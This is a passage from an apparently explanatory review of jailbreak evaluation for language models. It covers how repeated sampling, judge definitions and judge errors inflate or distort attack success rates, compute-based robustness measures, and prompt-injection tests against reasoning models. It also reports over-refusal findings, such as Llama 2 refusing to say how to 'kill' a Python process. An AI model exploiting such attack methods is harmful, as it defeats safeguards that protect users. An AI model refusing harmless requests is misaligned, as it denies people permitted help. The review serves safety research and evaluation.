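The number of responses each attack was allowed also affected the ranking. On one model, an attack allowed up to 25 responses per request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for an attack allowed only one. When both were allowed up to five, the first attack's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The researchers had also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

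Finally, they gave Llama 2, a 2023 model, each of the 50 requests 100 times without any attack. With one response per request, the rate had been 0% by all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% by the phrase list, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT judge. One of the researchers read the responses and estimated 42%.

If every request had the same chance of success, a chance of about 0.7% per response would produce a success rate of 50% after 100 responses to each request. A test with one response to each of the 50 requests would then find no failures about 70% of the time. A model can therefore refuse every request once and still be likely to comply with many of them when the requests are repeated.

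The study's models are small and mostly old, Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, and the model behind the StrongREJECT judge also helped construct some of the attacks. The exact rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is far too large to be chance.

### What counts as a failure

These judges disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a model receives a request that its policy requires it to refuse. The table shows how four possible responses would count under three definitions of failure.

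| Response | No refusal | Policy violation | Usable harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear refusal | No failure | No failure | No failure |
| Irrelevant or meaningless text | Failure | Usually no failure | No failure |
| Confident but wrong instructions | Failure | Usually a failure | No failure |
| Correct, complete instructions | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Each definition suits a different question. Non-refusal is easy to check, but it mostly measures wording. A company checking whether its model follows the rules needs the policy definition, while someone estimating the danger to the public needs to know whether the response would work.

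Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, use a strict version of the last definition, which requires a response to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to act on. They tested existing judging methods on 154 responses in which models had tried to give a false answer instead of refusing. Five counted between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks. Their new method, which checks each step of a response against web sources, still counted 42%. Nobody had independently confirmed that every answer was wrong, so some of these verdicts may have been correct.

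On three of four public benchmarks, the stricter method rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled responses that earlier work had counted as successes. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues present the method as a supplement to checks for refusals and policy violations. A response that offers help with a crime but gets the details wrong still breaks the model's rules, and a more capable model might give the correct details.

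### How judges' mistakes distort the rate

Even with an agreed definition, a judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For one response per request, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected rate is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. On model A, it recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the reported rate is 46%. On model B, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. Model B looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its responses. In practice, one team found that its judges often mistook a particular model's safe responses for harmful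 ones but rarely did so with other models.

Accuracy can also overstate how well a judge identifies successful attacks when most attacks fail. In one test set of 330 responses to attacks, people labelled 73 as successful, so a judge that called every attack a failure would be right 78% of the time. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that two existing judging methods were about 80% accurate on this set, but only about 53% of the attacks they counted as successful had actually succeeded.

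Some judges agree with people more often than others. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on the same responses, using the same language model for the five that need one. The best judge, which divides a request into smaller questions and scores each answer, agreed with people on 95.2% of the 330 responses and on 92.3% of a separate set of 400. A judge that gives a single overall verdict agreed on 85.5% of the 330, and more than a third of the successes it reported were false. Mu notes that each dataset came from a team that had also proposed one of the judges, so the dataset and that judge may share assumptions about what success means.

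Judges do much worse on responses chosen to be difficult. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit, compares four judges with 6,642 human labels. An automatic judge had already flagged all of these responses as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a majority vote may not help.

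The audit left out obvious refusals, which judges recognise easily and which make up most attempts, so its figures do not mean that a judge is wrong about half of all responses. It also cannot show how many harmful responses the first judge missed. But an attack that generates thousands of responses and keeps any that the judge flags will collect the kind of difficult cases the audit covered. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false success among 100 of them is about 63%, by the same formula as for real successes.

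The audit corrects for this by multiplying a success rate by the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. People labelled a response as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if its instructions would have failed. The corrected rates would therefore probably be even lower under the definition that Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues use.

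### Measuring what an attack costs

An attack success rate measured over ten attempts treats a model that fails on the first attempt the same as one that fails on the tenth. Security engineers instead ask about a system's work factor, the effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. Tseng and colleagues proposed a similar measure for programs that play Go.

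They plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average number of operations used per request, and summarise the curve by the number of operations at which that share first reaches 50%. If the share never reaches 50% within the permitted attempts, they treat this number as infinite. A second summary, average efficiency, measures how much risk the attacker gains per operation.

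Two versions of a model differed more in the compute needed to attack them than in how often the attacks succeeded. An attack that needed little compute succeeded on 99% of requests to the version with 0.5 billion parameters and 94% of requests to the version with 7 billion, but the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate rose from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion operations. For an attack that needed much more compute, that figure rose from 20 to 400 trillion, and the success rate fell from 99% to 73%.

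However, a larger model needs more operations for every response, whether or not it is safer. Each step of the compute-intensive attack takes a number of operations almost proportional to the model's size, which grew about 15-fold. Most of the 20-fold increase in compute would therefore have occurred even if the attack had succeeded on both models after the same number of steps. Also, an attacker who uses a model on a company's servers does not pay for those operations directly.

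The same study compares a model with a version that had received extra safety training. The low-compute attack needed slightly more computation to reach a 50% success rate on the safety-trained version (24.5 trillion operations, up from 21.2 trillion). The high-compute attack never reached 50% on the original but did on the safety-trained version, using 189 trillion operations. A claim that a model has become more robust therefore has to specify the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a single language model as the judge, so its mistakes affect the compute figures as well as the success rates.

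### Why refusing everything looks safe

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, just as a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define two rates:

- **Over-refusal rate** = P(refusal | harmless request)
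- **Harmful-compliance rate** = P(unsafe response | harmful request)

They measured both for 21 open models on four sets of requests. The table shows some of the results for OR-Bench, which includes many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
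| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata-7B refused far more harmless requests than Qwen-2.5-7B and also complied with far more harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so how often a model refused harmless requests barely predicted how often it complied with harmful ones. The models differ in many ways, however, so this result does not rule out a trade-off within a single model. Making a model more cautious might still reduce its compliance with harmful requests but increase its refusals of harmless ones.

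The measured rate of over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, also depends on the test. Airavata-7B refused only 1.56% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which pairs safe questions with similar unsafe ones. One safe question is how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. Llama 2 refused to answer it, partly on the grounds that it could not help anyone harm a living being.

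Two judges from different developers agreed almost perfectly on which models refused too much (r = 0.99), but much less on which complied with harmful requests (r = 0.36). On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-compliance rate was 0.11% as measured by one judge and 1.12% by the other. People and programs can usually recognize a refusal, but whether a response with warnings or partial help counts as harmful depends on the judge's threshold.

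Most of these tests use each request once. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) instead uses groups of requests that mean the same thing, and checks whether rewording a request turns an answer into a refusal. Switching to a refusal in this way is a sensitivity error, because the correct response has stayed the same.

### When the policy itself is ambiguous

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model becomes more robust when it reasons for longer before answering. They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not train them against the attacks. In one task, the model solved an arithmetic problem while an attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it answered a question from a web page that contained an attacker's instructions. Both tasks have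 an unambiguous test of success, and on the web task people always agreed with the automatic grader. In most tasks with such a test, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

Later studies found limits to this benefit. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, saw similar gains in smaller open models, but found that longer reasoning made them less robust if the intermediate steps were accessible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data.

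The result was different for requests involving misuse. An automated attacker allowed up to 25 attempts consistently succeeded within a few, no matter how long the model reasoned. Human graders also often disagreed about whether a response was harmful. For example, a response to a request for help with plagiarism might contain only general information or enough detail to help someone plagiarize, and the policy does not define the boundary exactly.

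Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result to a mismatch between the grader and the policy, not to a lack of robustness. Much of the requested information has legitimate uses, so the attacker could often find a version of the request that showed no bad intent and that the policy allowed the model to answer. But the grader compared the response with the original request and counted the attack as a success if the response contained any useful information.

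This is the same problem as copying a picture's label to an altered version. The correct response to the original request was to refuse, and the grader kept that label even when the new request deserved an answer. The model had failed under the corrupted-instance definition, but under the error-region definition it had failed only if the policy also prohibited answering the new request. An attacker may still get something dangerous from a permitted answer, but then the policy is at fault, and longer reasoning about how to apply it will not help.

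Zaremba and colleagues compare the policy to a law and the model to the judge who applies it. They mainly test whether longer reasoning helps the model apply clear policies, and leave writing better policies to other research.

They also had forty people attack o1-preview on sensitive subjects such as extremism and self-harm, and experts judged whether each response broke OpenAI's policies. The average number of attempts per success rose from 11.0 at the shortest reasoning setting to 22.6 at the longest, though the three settings in between hardly differed. Longer reasoning therefore seemed to help even on these subjects when the experts applied the policies the model was meant to follow.
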